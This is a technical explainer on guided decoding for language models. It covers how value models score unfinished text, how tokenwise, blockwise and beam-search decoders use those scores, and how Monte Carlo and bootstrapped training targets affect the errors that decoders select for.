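# How guided decoding exploits errors in learned values of unfinished text

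## Prefix values and the decoding procedures that use them

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the text so far. A sampler draws one token and appends it, and the process repeats until the sampler draws a special end token. Guided decoding changes this loop without retraining the language model. A second network, the value model, scores unfinished responses by how well they are likely to turn out, and the scores influence which tokens or passages stay in the response. Developers can use this to steer a model towards safer or more accurate answers, and they can adjust the strength of the steering for each request.

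Researchers call the frozen language model the base model. A prefix is the prompt together with the part of the response written so far.

### Text generation as a tree

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, every node below it is a prefix, every branch adds one token, and every leaf is a finished response. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this tree to classify the ways of using extra computation on an answer. A system can lengthen a single path, generate many leaves and choose among them, or compare unfinished prefixes. Guided decoding compares unfinished prefixes, and it must do so without examining most of their continuations, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token continuations.

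*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) assigns zero reward to every token except the end token, which receives the reward for the whole response. For a mathematics problem, the reward may be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For a chat assistant, it is usually the output of a reward model, a network trained on human judgements of which of two responses is better.

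*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that that reward model can give half-written responses any score, because training on complete responses constrains only the scores of complete responses. Prefixes therefore need a score of their own, and there is more than one option for what it should measure.

### Three values for one prefix

The simplest candidate is the prefix value, the average final reward if the base model finishes the response by itself:

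V(prefix) = E[reward], averaged over base-model completions of the prefix.

When the reward is either 0 or 1, this average is a probability. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), for example, defines a prefix's value as the probability that the base model's completion will be safe, and uses a separate symbol for the value when another model or decoder completes the text. The value of a prefix equals the average of the values of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities for those tokens.

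The soft value gives extra weight to good completions:

V_soft(prefix) = β log E[exp(reward/β)], again averaged over base-model completions.

The exponential magnifies high rewards before averaging, and the logarithm returns the result to the scale of the reward. The positive number β sets how strong the magnification is.

The value under the best possible continuation is the highest reward of any leaf below the prefix, however unlikely the base model is to reach that leaf.

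For every prefix, the soft value lies between the ordinary average and the best reward available. It is close to the average when β is very large and rises to the best reward as β shrinks towards zero. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) states the latter limit for any base distribution that gives every token some probability.

### KL divergence and the tokenwise rule

A decoder that chased reward alone could end up writing text that the base model would almost never produce, and much of the base model's fluency and knowledge might go with it. Most formulations therefore charge for departures from the base model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a guided distribution π and a base distribution p over the next token z,

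KL(π‖p) = Σ π(z) log(π(z)/p(z)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If guidance raises a token's probability from 0.1 under the base model to 1, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

Mudgal and colleagues' method, controlled decoding, chooses the next-token distribution that maximises λ times the expected gain in prefix value, minus this divergence. The number λ is the price of reward in units of divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(z) to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives log(π(z)/p(z)) = λV(prefix + z) + constant, and so

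π(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(λ × V(prefix + z)).

In practice an estimate from the value model replaces V. The tokenwise procedure is then short:

1. Compute the base model's probability for each candidate next token.
2. Append each candidate to the prefix and estimate the value of the result.
3. Multiply each probability by exp(λ × estimated value), rescale so that they sum to one, and sample.

At λ = 0, the decoder is the base model. The table below shows one decision among three tokens. Its last column uses a different rule, which draws four tokens from the base model and keeps the one with the highest estimated value.

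| Next token | Estimated value | Base model | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Average estimated value | | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| KL from base model | | 0 | 0.14 | 2.00 | 0.52 |

For λ = 2, the three weights are 0.60 × exp(0.4) = 0.90, 0.30 × exp(1.0) = 0.82 and 0.10 × exp(1.8) = 0.60. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities shown. The decoder still writes X most often. At λ = 10, it writes Z almost every time, which produces a divergence of 2.0 for a single token.

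### Blocks and beams

Scoring every candidate token is expensive, and one token is often too little text to judge. Mudgal and colleagues also propose blockwise best-of-K, which applies the rule in the table's last column to longer passages:

1. Sample K continuations of M tokens each from the base model.
2. Estimate the value of the prefix with each continuation attached.
3. Keep the highest-scoring continuation, discard the rest, and repeat until a kept block contains the end token.

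If M is at least the length of the response, this becomes ordinary best-of-K sampling. The procedure has no λ, so the strength of guidance depends on K and the number of blocks. For a response of L tokens, Mudgal and colleagues bound the divergence from the base model by (log K − (K−1)/K) × ⌈L/M⌉. With L = 128 and K = 6, the bound is about 3.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 15.3 for blocks of 8. Shorter blocks require more choices, each of which can move the text further from what the base model would have written.

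Step-level beam search keeps several prefixes alive at once. It is common in mathematical reasoning, where a "step" is typically a line of the solution. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe it as follows:

1. Sample K first steps and keep the b with the highest estimated values.
2. From each kept prefix, sample K/b possible next steps.
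3. Pool all K extended prefixes, keep the top b, and continue until the solutions are complete.
4. Return the finished solution with the highest value.

With b = 1 this is blockwise best-of-K, except that the blocks are reasoning steps of varying length.

Tokenwise guidance and blockwise best-of-K compare only continuations of the same prefix, so an error that raises all of their scores equally has no effect. The wider beam also compares continuations of different prefixes, so an error shared by all continuations of one prefix affects which prefixes survive. Even with exact values, a narrow beam can keep a harmful step and drop a helpful one. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a beam of two, where a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 stays because it started from a promising prefix, while a step that raises the chance by 0.20 from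 a weaker prefix drops out.

None of these procedures erases text once it is in the response, and beam search does not return to a prefix it has dropped. Hariri and colleagues point out that once a search has pruned every ancestor of a correct leaf, later computation cannot recover that leaf.

### Why the choice of value matters

Even if the value model makes no errors, the decoder can choose badly when the values measure a different quantity from the one it should base its choice on.

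Prefix values and soft values can rank the same two prefixes differently. Suppose every completion of prefix A earns a reward of 0.5, while completions of prefix B earn 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The prefix values are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so A ranks higher. With β = 0.1, A's soft value is still 0.5, since its reward never varies. For B, the average of exp(reward/0.1) is 0.4 × 22,026 + 0.6 × 1, or about 8,811. The logarithm of that average is 9.08, and multiplying by 0.1 gives a soft value of 0.91. B now ranks well above A, and it ranks higher for any β below about 1.23.

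The ranking flips because guidance also affects the tokens that follow the choice. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write A or B, and B's outcome depends entirely on the next token. A tokenwise decoder with λ = 10 and exact prefix values chooses A 73% of the time. When it chooses B, it then compares a token worth 1 with a token worth 0, and picks the right one more than 99.9% of the time. B is therefore worth almost 1 under guidance, while its prefix value of 0.4 assumes that the base model continues unguided. Over both decisions, this decoder averages 0.63, whereas the same rule with soft values in place of prefix values averages 0.99.

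Soft values also include a penalty for steering away from the base model. B's soft value is 0.91 rather than 1 because steering into a branch that the base model takes 40% of the time produces a divergence of log(1/0.4) = 0.92, and multiplying this by β = 0.1 gives a reward penalty of 0.09.

The prefix value is still correct if the decoder makes one guided choice and then lets the base model finish alone, and in that case A is the better pick. Hariri and colleagues accordingly define the right score for a search that commits to one prefix as the expected reward under whatever procedure completes the text. A decoder that keeps guiding completes the text itself, so the right score depends on its own behaviour, which in turn depends on values it has yet to learn. In *Transfer Q*, Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by averaging the reward over completions from a model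 already fine-tuned towards the same or a related reward. They argue that these completions resemble optimal continuations more closely than the base model's do.

The soft value avoids the circle in another way. Consider the whole response at once, and look for the distribution over responses that maximises expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. The answer gives each response a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β). *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) contains a short proof of how to sample from this distribution token by token. The probability of the next token is the total weight of all responses that pass through it, divided by the total weight of all responses that share the current prefix. The terms for text already written cancel, which leaves

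π(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(V_soft(prefix + z)/β).

This is the tokenwise rule with λ = 1/β and a different value in the exponent. The right-hand side does not depend on the optimal guided decoder, because the soft value is an average over base-model completions. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this simplification to the structure of the tree. Appending a given token to a prefix always gives the same new prefix, so the only randomness is in the choice of tokens.

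Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to controlled decoding and prove it with a tree much like the one above. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1, and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 under the base model. As the KL penalty goes to zero, a decoder that uses prefix values chooses the first branch, while the optimal decoder chooses the second and gets the reward of 1. Mudgal and colleagues' theorem still holds because it concerns a narrower objective, which weighs one token at a time and assumes the base model will write the rest of the response. They call this formulation more restrictive than the whole-response one. But the whole-response objective seems the more natural description of the task for a decoder that guides every token.

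The measured difference is smaller than in the toy trees. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as base model, Zhou and colleagues' soft-value decoder solved 78.4% of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K test set, against 77.8% for guidance by prefix values, and its KL divergence was 2.65 instead of 6.39. On the harder MATH problems with Llama 3.1, the scores were 46.7% and 45.3%, and the divergences 8.69 and 26.8. The two systems also differ in how they gather training data and in their loss function. In Zhou and colleagues' validation runs on GSM8K, changing the loss moved accuracy by 0.9 points and a second round of data collection moved it by 1.2, so the accuracy gap cannot be attributed to the soft value alone. The theory predicts the much lower divergence, but that result also reflects the other differences between the systems.

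Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, go further and argue that a prefix's value should not depend on the base model, because the base model is what one wants to improve. In their example, one prefix always leads to a reward of 4, and another leads with equal chance to 6 or −6. Their expected rewards are 4 and 0, but their best continuations are worth 4 and 6, and Rashid and colleagues train their value model to prefer the second prefix. However, the best-continuation value ignores how hard that continuation is for a decoder to find. A prefix from which the base model succeeds once in a million attempts has a best-continuation value of 1, the same as a prefix from which it always succeeds. Its soft value at β = 0.1 is 0.002. Since a response can usually recover from a bad start by announcing a mistake and starting over, best-continuation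 values may barely differ between the prefixes of long responses.

### Process reward models

Much of the experimental work on guided decoding uses process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the term for a model that predicts whether a step is correct, and notes that other work uses it for a model that predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer. These predictions can differ. A correct step may lead into an approach that the base model cannot finish, and an incorrect step may contain a slip that the base model usually catches in a later line.

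The training labels determine which of the two a model learns. Human annotators can mark steps as right or wrong, but this is expensive. The usual automatic method has a language model complete the solution several times from each step and checks the final answers. A model trained on these labels is a value model, even if it is called something else. *SCAN* (2025) describes such a model as estimating only the completing model's potential to reach the correct answer.

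Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the effect of this substitution. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, models trained on automatic labels averaged an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions) of 40.2, against 56.5 for a model trained on a smaller set of human labels. When the task was to choose the best of eight complete solutions, all the models had accuracies between 64.4% and 65.5%. The weakness at finding errors is a serious defect for auditing reasoning, but it matters less for guided decoding, which needs to predict where a prefix will lead. Yu and colleagues argue that estimates of future success are the better guide there for this reason.

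*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) compares two kinds of automatic label. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, which estimates the prefix value. (Soft labels are unrelated to the soft value.) A hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. With eight completions, a step from which the model succeeds 10% of the time gets a hard label of 1 in 57% of cases, and a step with a 40% success rate gets one in 98% of cases. As the number of completions grows, hard labels approach the value under the best possible continuation.

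The choice of completing model also matters. Setlur and colleagues prefer to score a step by its progress, the change it makes to the chance of success, as measured with a separate "prover" model. If the prover is too weak, it fails from almost every prefix, so no step appears to make progress. A very strong prover also makes the steps look alike, because it succeeds even after a step that merely restates the question.

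### Wrong target, poor estimate, selection on error

So far the values have been exact, and the only fault has been estimating the wrong quantity. More training data does not fix this, because even a perfect estimate of the base-model average leads the decoder to A.

A value model can also estimate the right quantity badly. It learns from a limited number of completions and must generalise to prefixes it has never seen. For instance, five completions of prefix B will all fail 8% of the time, and in that case a label based on them would put the value of B at zero.

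A decoder that keeps the highest-scoring prefixes keeps overestimates more often than underestimates, even if the value model's errors average out to zero across all prefixes. Suppose token Z's true value were 0.1, but the value model still gave it the 0.9 shown in the table. The base model, which rarely writes Z, would earn an average reward of 0.28. The decoder at λ = 10 would average 0.12, although the value model's estimates would put it at 0.88. Guided decoding exploits an error when it selects a prefix because its score is too high, which lowers the true reward.

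Fixing one fault can make another worse. Suppose the base model succeeds from some prefix once in 10,000 attempts, and the value model estimates the chance as 1 in 100. The error in the prefix value is less than one percentage point, and no decoder would prefer this prefix to A. At β = 0.1, the same error raises the soft value from 0.12 to 0.54, which is above A's 0.5.

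## Training the value model: full outcomes or bootstrapped targets

Developers can observe only how complete responses turn out, so they have to convert those outcomes into training labels for unfinished text. Monte Carlo training labels each prefix with the final reward of a response that begins with it. These labels are noisy but correct on average. Bootstrapping labels a prefix with the value model's current estimate for a later prefix, and over many updates the final reward comes to affect the estimates for earlier prefixes. Bootstrapped labels vary less than Monte Carlo labels, but they include any errors in the later estimates.

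### Four targets for one response

Take a response of T tokens with final reward R, and write V(t) for the value model's current estimate after t tokens. As before, the whole reward arrives with the end token. The common training targets for V(t) are:

- Monte Carlo: R
- TD(0), the one-step temporal-difference target: V(t+1)
- n-step: V(t+n)
- TD(λ): (1−λ) × [V(t+1) + λV(t+2) + … + λ^(T−t−2) V(T−1)] + λ^(T−t−1) × R

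A complete response needs no estimate, so R replaces V wherever a target reaches the end. TD(λ) mixes n-step targets of every length, and λ sets how far ahead most of the weight lies. At λ = 0 it equals TD(0), and at λ = 1 it equals the Monte Carlo target. (This λ has nothing to do with the λ that sets the strength of guidance in the tokenwise rule.)

The table applies each target to a successful response of four tokens.

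| Tokens written | Current estimate | Monte Carlo | TD(0) | 2-step | TD(λ), λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the prompt alone, the TD(λ) target is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.61.

Training moves each estimate part of the way to its target. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the gap between a bootstrapped target and the current estimate the TD error, and multiplies it by a learning rate to get the size of the move. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Monte Carlo target raises the estimate after one token from 0.60 to 0.64. TD(0) lowers it to 0.58, although the response succeeded, because the estimate after two tokens is only 0.40. Under TD(0), the reward enters only the target for the last unfinished prefix. This raises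 that prefix's estimate from 0.70 to 0.73, so the prefix before it has a slightly higher target on the next pass.

### How noisy full outcomes are

*Reinforcement Learning* attributes the high variance of Monte Carlo estimates to returns that sum many random rewards. A language model's response usually earns only one reward, at the end. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) therefore question whether value training for language models needs the variance reduction that is standard in robot simulations and Atari games.

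A single reward can still be very noisy. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 and a prefix has a true value of p. One rollout, meaning one completion sampled from the base model, then has an outcome with variance p(1−p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. If a developer averages N rollouts for each of two prefixes with values near 0.5, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.25/N).

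For values near 0.5, reducing the standard error of a difference to 0.01 takes N = 5,000 rollouts per prefix. At that precision, the estimates rank two prefixes correctly about 98% of the time if their true values differ by 0.02. With completions of 500 tokens, each prefix requires 2.5 million tokens. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) reports a top speed of 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia A100 processor, so each prefix would take more than eight minutes. The paper uses 256 rollouts as ground truth and nine in its training method, which give standard errors of 0.044 and 0.24 for a difference between values near 0.5. Prefixes with more predictable outcomes need fewer rollouts. At values near 0.02, about 400 per prefix are enough for a standard error of 0.01.

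Developers avoid most of this cost by training a network on one noisy label per prefix. Yu and colleagues call the result an outcome-supervised value model. They sample several solutions to each question, check the final answers, and copy the resulting 0 or 1 to every token of the solution. The method works because, for an estimate V of a prefix with true value p, the expected squared error is

E[(V − R)²] = (V − p)² + p(1−p).

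The noise adds a constant to the loss that V cannot affect, so the loss is smallest when V equals the true value. Yu and colleagues show that on a finite training set, the loss is smallest when the estimate for a prefix equals the share of successes among the sampled solutions that pass through it. Most long prefixes occur only once, however, so this share is 0 or 1. A network that fitted the training set perfectly would have memorised the chance outcomes of individual solutions. The method therefore relies on the network averaging over similar prefixes. Long responses help less than their length suggests, because all 500 labels in a 500-token response come from the same outcome.

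It can still work well. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Yu and colleagues' guided beam search solved 78.7% of puzzles with 20 sampled paths. Sampling 20 complete solutions and picking one with an outcome-trained scorer solved 65.3%. On GSM8K, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as base model, beam search scored 69.0% and the sampling method 65.5%. These comparisons slightly favor beam search because each of its scores is the best over several beam widths.

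The same experiments compared outcome labels with labels for the correctness of each step. In the Game of 24, a model trained on step correctness failed as a guide. A legal piece of arithmetic often doesn't help reach 24, and the correctness labels matched labels that also required the step to help reach the answer only 56.9% of the time. On GSM8K they matched 98.6% of the time, and the two kinds of training worked equally well. With 20 paths, 65.8% of the solutions in the final beam were correct under outcome labels and 65.9% under step labels. Training on labels that required a step to be both correct and helpful raised this to 67.4%, and in the Game of 24 the model also learned faster from these labels. Yu and colleagues suggest that GSM8K is small for its difficulty, so detailed labels make better use of it. Outcome labels need no annotators but may require many more solutions.

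A value network can also fit outcome labels well but still be poor at choosing between next steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues studied this in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that retrains the language model and uses a value network to estimate which tokens helped. They trained the value network on full outcomes, and its predictions accounted for 70–90% of the variance in those outcomes. But when they sampled five possible next steps from one prefix, the network picked the best step at close to the chance rate for most of training. Averages of nine rollouts picked the best step much more often.

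The network probably struggles to tell two next steps apart because success rates differ greatly between easy and hard problems, while most single steps barely change the chance of success. It can therefore account for most of the variance just by recognising the problem. PPO may also contribute to the weakness, because it changes the language model, and therefore the true values, throughout training. With a frozen base model, the true values stay fixed.

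### What bootstrapping can gain in a tree

Bootstrapping saves data when different trajectories pass through the same state. If two openings in a board game lead to the same position, every game played from there improves the estimates for both openings. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) prove that, for systems with finitely many states, the amount of pooling between trajectories fully determines how much TD learning reduces the mean squared error relative to Monte Carlo. The reduction can be enormous or nonexistent.

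In a tree of exact prefixes, a table of bootstrapped values gives the same estimate as Monte Carlo averaging over the same rollouts. Once two rollouts diverge, they never reach the same prefix again, because each prefix contains all the text before it. Suppose ten rollouts start from one prefix. Six continue with token X and one of them succeeds, three continue with Y and two succeed, and one continues with Z and succeeds. The Monte Carlo estimate is 4/10. The bootstrapped estimate is 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1, which is also 0.4.

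A network can restore some of the pooling by generalising. Two solutions may start differently, one with algebra and one with a list of cases, and arrive at the same equation. If the network gives similar values to the two prefixes that end at that equation, outcomes from either solution improve both estimates, and bootstrapping passes the improvement back to both openings. Monte Carlo training labels each opening only with the outcomes of its own completions. Cheikhi and Russo also prove that TD learning can be much better than Monte Carlo at estimating the difference between two states' values, which a decoder depends on. The error in TD's estimate depends on how soon trajectories from the two states cross. But their theorems concern states that recur exactly, so they do not directly cover solutions that only resemble each other.

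The pooling is harmful when similar texts have different values. One wrong digit can take a solution from a 90% chance of success to almost none while barely changing the text. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) contrasts the two kinds of target using a value function with sharp jumps that the model cannot fit. If a network blurs such a jump and estimates 0.5 on both sides, TD(0) carries the 0.5 back to earlier prefixes, whereas Monte Carlo training still labels those prefixes with the observed outcomes.

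Because the base model's next-token probabilities are known, a one-step target can average the estimated values of all possible next tokens instead of sampling one. Most reinforcement learning problems do not allow this. The three tokens in the previous section's table have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and estimated values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the exact average is 0.36. If the estimates are correct, the standard deviation for this prefix is 0.48 for a Monte Carlo label, 0.22 for a TD(0) target from one sampled token, and zero for the exact average.

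The exact average can still be wrong. In the earlier case where Z is really worth 0.1, the target stays at 0.36 instead of 0.28 however often training repeats it. Only a better estimate for Z can remove the error. Bootstrapped targets vary much less than Monte Carlo labels but, unlike them, may be centered on the wrong value. Researchers call this the bias-variance trade-off.

### Controlled decoding's two losses

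Mudgal and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in 2023–24, using a small PaLM 2 model from Google both as the base model and as the starting point for the value model. Their Monte Carlo version, CD-FUDGE, takes its name from an earlier method and minimises

½ Σ (V(t) − R)²,

summed over the tokens of a response. Their bootstrapped version, CD-Q, replaces R with the exact average:

½ Σ (V(t) − target(t))², where target(t) = Σ p(z) × V(prefix + z),

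with the second sum running over all possible next tokens z. For a complete response, the target is R. Each training step treats the target as a fixed number, although it comes from the network that the step is about to change.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that training CD-FUDGE on the base model's own responses leads to a stationary point of the loss against the true prefix values. For CD-Q, they cite a convergence proof for a modified procedure. However, CD-Q can learn from responses the base model did not write, as long as the base model is available to supply next-token probabilities.

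CD-Q and CD-FUDGE differed most clearly when the reward was the logarithm of the response's length. Blockwise best-of-K with CD-Q and K = 6 matched ordinary best-of-50 sampling in length and KL divergence, while blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse. The researchers then used both scorers to predict the length of finished responses. CD-FUDGE's predictions were far noisier, even though both losses use the true reward as the target for finished responses. The researchers suspect that this noise caused CD-FUDGE's poor blockwise results.

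The length task probably favours exact averaging. A response's length depends on when the sampler draws the end token, and CD-Q includes that token's probability in its average at every position. If the base model ends a response with probability 0.01 after each token, the remaining length averages 100 tokens with a standard deviation almost as large, and the Monte Carlo labels contain all of that variation.

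The advantage disappeared on helpfulness and harmlessness. CD-FUDGE identified the response people preferred in 62.9% of test pairs and CD-Q in 63.1%, a gap of about three pairs in 1,500. The reward model that supplied their training signal scored 70.9%. Blockwise decoding with either scorer improved the responses substantially, but neither matched best-of-K. Less noisy targets did not help here, and the gap between the value models and the reward model suggests that both lost much of the signal in training.

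### Long responses and the fading reward

The case against bootstrapping is strongest for long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics and found that its answers soon became shorter and less accurate. They traced the collapse to two faults in the value model.

One fault came from initialising the value model from a reward model, a common choice because both output a single number for a text. This reward model had been trained only on complete responses and gave lower scores to less complete prefixes, so estimated values rose as the text grew, whatever its quality. PPO credits tokens with the rises in estimated value that follow them, so early tokens received too much credit, and the language model learned to write shorter responses. The same bias would mislead a step-level beam search with steps of unequal length,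 because a longer step would score higher just for being longer.

The remedy was to freeze the language model, sample responses from it and train the value model on full outcomes before starting PPO. In one comparison, accuracy on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, was 20.6% after 50 steps of this pretraining, 30.1% after 100 and 25.1% after 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting in the longest run.

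The other fault was the common setting of λ = 0.95. In the TD(λ) target, the weight on the final reward shrinks by a factor of 0.95 for every token between the prefix and the end. For a prefix 100 tokens from the end, the weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and the value model's own estimates supply the rest. Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the value model, which gives Monte Carlo targets. They kept a lower λ for updating the language model, where noise does more harm.

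With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME and the full method, which uses both remedies, scored 41.9%. The paper's headline result is a rise from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the 49.0% comes from runs with twice that limit. Pretraining without separate λ values reached 29.4%. That run has the same AIME and science scores as a run with λ = 1 for both networks, though their programming scores differ. If the two runs used the same settings, the rise from 29.4% to 41.9% measures the benefit of a lower λ for the language model and is not evidence about value targets.

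*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a later system from the same company, ByteDance, provides better evidence. It scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, but only 11% without value pretraining. Without the separate λ values it scored 33%, a drop the researchers attribute to the fading reward.

The 0.6% figure is for a single update, and later updates build on estimates that earlier ones have improved. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, the reward is 1, and each update replaces every estimate in a table with its TD(λ) target. With λ = 0.95, each update carries the reward back by 20 tokens on average. For the prefix in the 0.6% example, the estimate is 0.006 after one update, 0.44 after five and 0.97 after ten. For a prefix 1,000 tokens before the reward, the estimate reaches about one half after 50 updates and 0.98 after 65. If each update closes only a tenth of the gap to the target, reaching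 these values takes about ten times as many updates.

A low λ delays the reward signal, but repeated training can make up for the delay if the true values stay fixed. In PPO, they change as the language model changes. A value model for guided decoding uses a frozen base model and can train on the same responses many times, so λ = 0.95 would probably do less harm there than the PPO results suggest. A network also spreads the signal faster than a table does, because raising its estimate for one prefix also raises its estimates for similar ones. But if good and bad solutions have similar openings, the network may raise its estimates for both.

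### Smooth values can be wrong

*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses bootstrapping for a different purpose, to train a process reward model whose scores change smoothly from one reasoning step to the next. Each step in the training data is labelled correct or incorrect. A cosine function of the step's length converts the label into a reward, which lies between 1 and 2 for a correct step and between −10 and 0 for an incorrect one. The n-step target is the sum of the rewards for n steps and the estimated value of the following step, with later terms discounted. The method then clamps this sum to between 0 and 1.

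These targets no longer estimate a prefix value, because they add rewards for individual steps. The clamp also removes most of the bootstrapping in the one-step version. A correct step has a reward of at least 1 and no estimated value is negative, so the clamped target is always 1. An incorrect step has a reward below −1 over about 80% of the range of lengths, and the target is then 0. Under the published formulas, one-step training therefore uses almost the same labels as the baseline, which trains directly on the correctness marks.

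The measured gains are small and uneven. The researchers used each model to choose among sampled solutions to 500 MATH problems:

| Scoring model built on | Solutions per problem | Baseline | TDRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 128 | 53.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,024 | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 128 | 44.4% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 44.8% | 45.6% |

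The largest difference is 11 problems. The 58.4% result matches the one-step version in the paper's ablation. The two-step and three-step versions, which look further ahead, scored 56.2% and 56.8%. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 23.7% in tree search.

As evidence of smoothness, they report an average TD error of 0.174, against 0.281 for the baseline. But inaccurate values can also have a low TD error. A model that outputs 0.5 for every unfinished solution cannot distinguish between prefixes, yet its only TD error is 0.5 at the final step, which averages to 0.05 over a ten-step solution. Accurate values have to change sharply when a step greatly changes the chance that the solution is correct. In the earlier example with tokens X, Y and Z, correct values give an average absolute TD error of 0.19 between the prefix, whose value is 0.36, and the next token.

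In reinforcement learning, value estimates are known to sometimes match their bootstrapped targets and still be wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an engine-replacement example in which the Bellman error, the mismatch between an estimate and its one-step target, is zero while the values are far off. Zhang and colleagues also found that their model gives much lower scores than the baseline to the steps the baseline rates highest. This could help a decoder that seeks out high scores, but without rollouts from those steps, we can't tell whether the lower scores are more accurate.

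### Which target suits which data

The source of the training text matters most. Monte Carlo labels estimate the success rate of whoever finished the response. If an expert wrote the training data and succeeds from a prefix 90% of the time, while the base model would succeed 30% of the time, the label is too high by 0.6 on average, and more data from the expert will not correct it. A TD(0) target based on the expert's next token has the same problem. Averaging over next tokens with the base model's probabilities targets the base model's own success rate, but it needs estimates for tokens that never appear in the data. Errors in those estimates, and any maximisation inside the targets, can push values upwards.

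When the base model can write the training text itself, the choice depends on how much work it takes to generate and score a rollout. If answers are short and can be checked automatically, Monte Carlo is the natural choice, because a developer can sample several completions from each prefix, with most of them going to prefixes whose outcome is uncertain. Bootstrapping is more useful when each outcome takes a lot of work to obtain, for example when it requires a human judgement or a long sequence of tool calls, and when different responses often reach similar intermediate results.

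For long responses, the unit of bootstrapping matters as much as λ. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched settings from 0.95 to 1.0 for responses of up to 1,024 tokens and found 1.0 best. Zhang and colleagues found 0.8 best in their TD(λ) experiments, but their unit was a reasoning step, so 0.8 gives a horizon of about five steps, which may be a large part of a solution. A decoder that chooses between blocks needs estimates only where blocks end. With blocks of 100 tokens, the reward in a 2,000-token response passes back through 20 estimates instead of 2,000. However, there are far too many possible blocks to average over exactly, so the developer has to sample a few from the base model and average their estimated values.

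## How maximising and off-policy training inflate bootstrapped values

Controlled decoding's one-step target averages the estimated values of the possible next tokens. Q-learning, the best-known bootstrapping method in reinforcement learning, takes the highest estimate instead. In the earlier example with tokens X, Y and Z, the average is 0.36 and the maximum is 0.9. If all estimates are exact, repeated updates towards the maximum give the value under the best possible continuation. If the estimates have errors that average to zero, those errors also average out in the weighted mean, but the maximum tends to pick a token whose error is positive.

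Most of the evidence on this comes from video games and simulated robots. In that literature, an action is any choice the learner makes, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and Q is the estimated value of taking an action in a given situation. For text, an action is a next token z, and Q(prefix, z) is the value of prefix + z.

### The bias of a maximum

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for a simple case. Suppose m next tokens have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error, uniformly distributed between −ε and ε.

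1. A single error is below x with probability y = (x + ε)/2ε, which runs from 0 to 1 as x runs from −ε to ε.
2. All m errors are below x with probability y^m, so the largest error, on the 0-to-1 scale, has density m × y^(m−1).
3. The mean of the largest is ∫ y × m × y^(m−1) dy = m/(m+1).
4. On the original scale, this is 2ε × m/(m+1) − ε = ε(m−1)/(m+1).

On average, the maximum is too high by ε/3 with two tokens, 2ε/3 with five, and almost ε with 50,000. If a task discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, the target is inflated by γ times this amount. Rewards for text usually have no discount.

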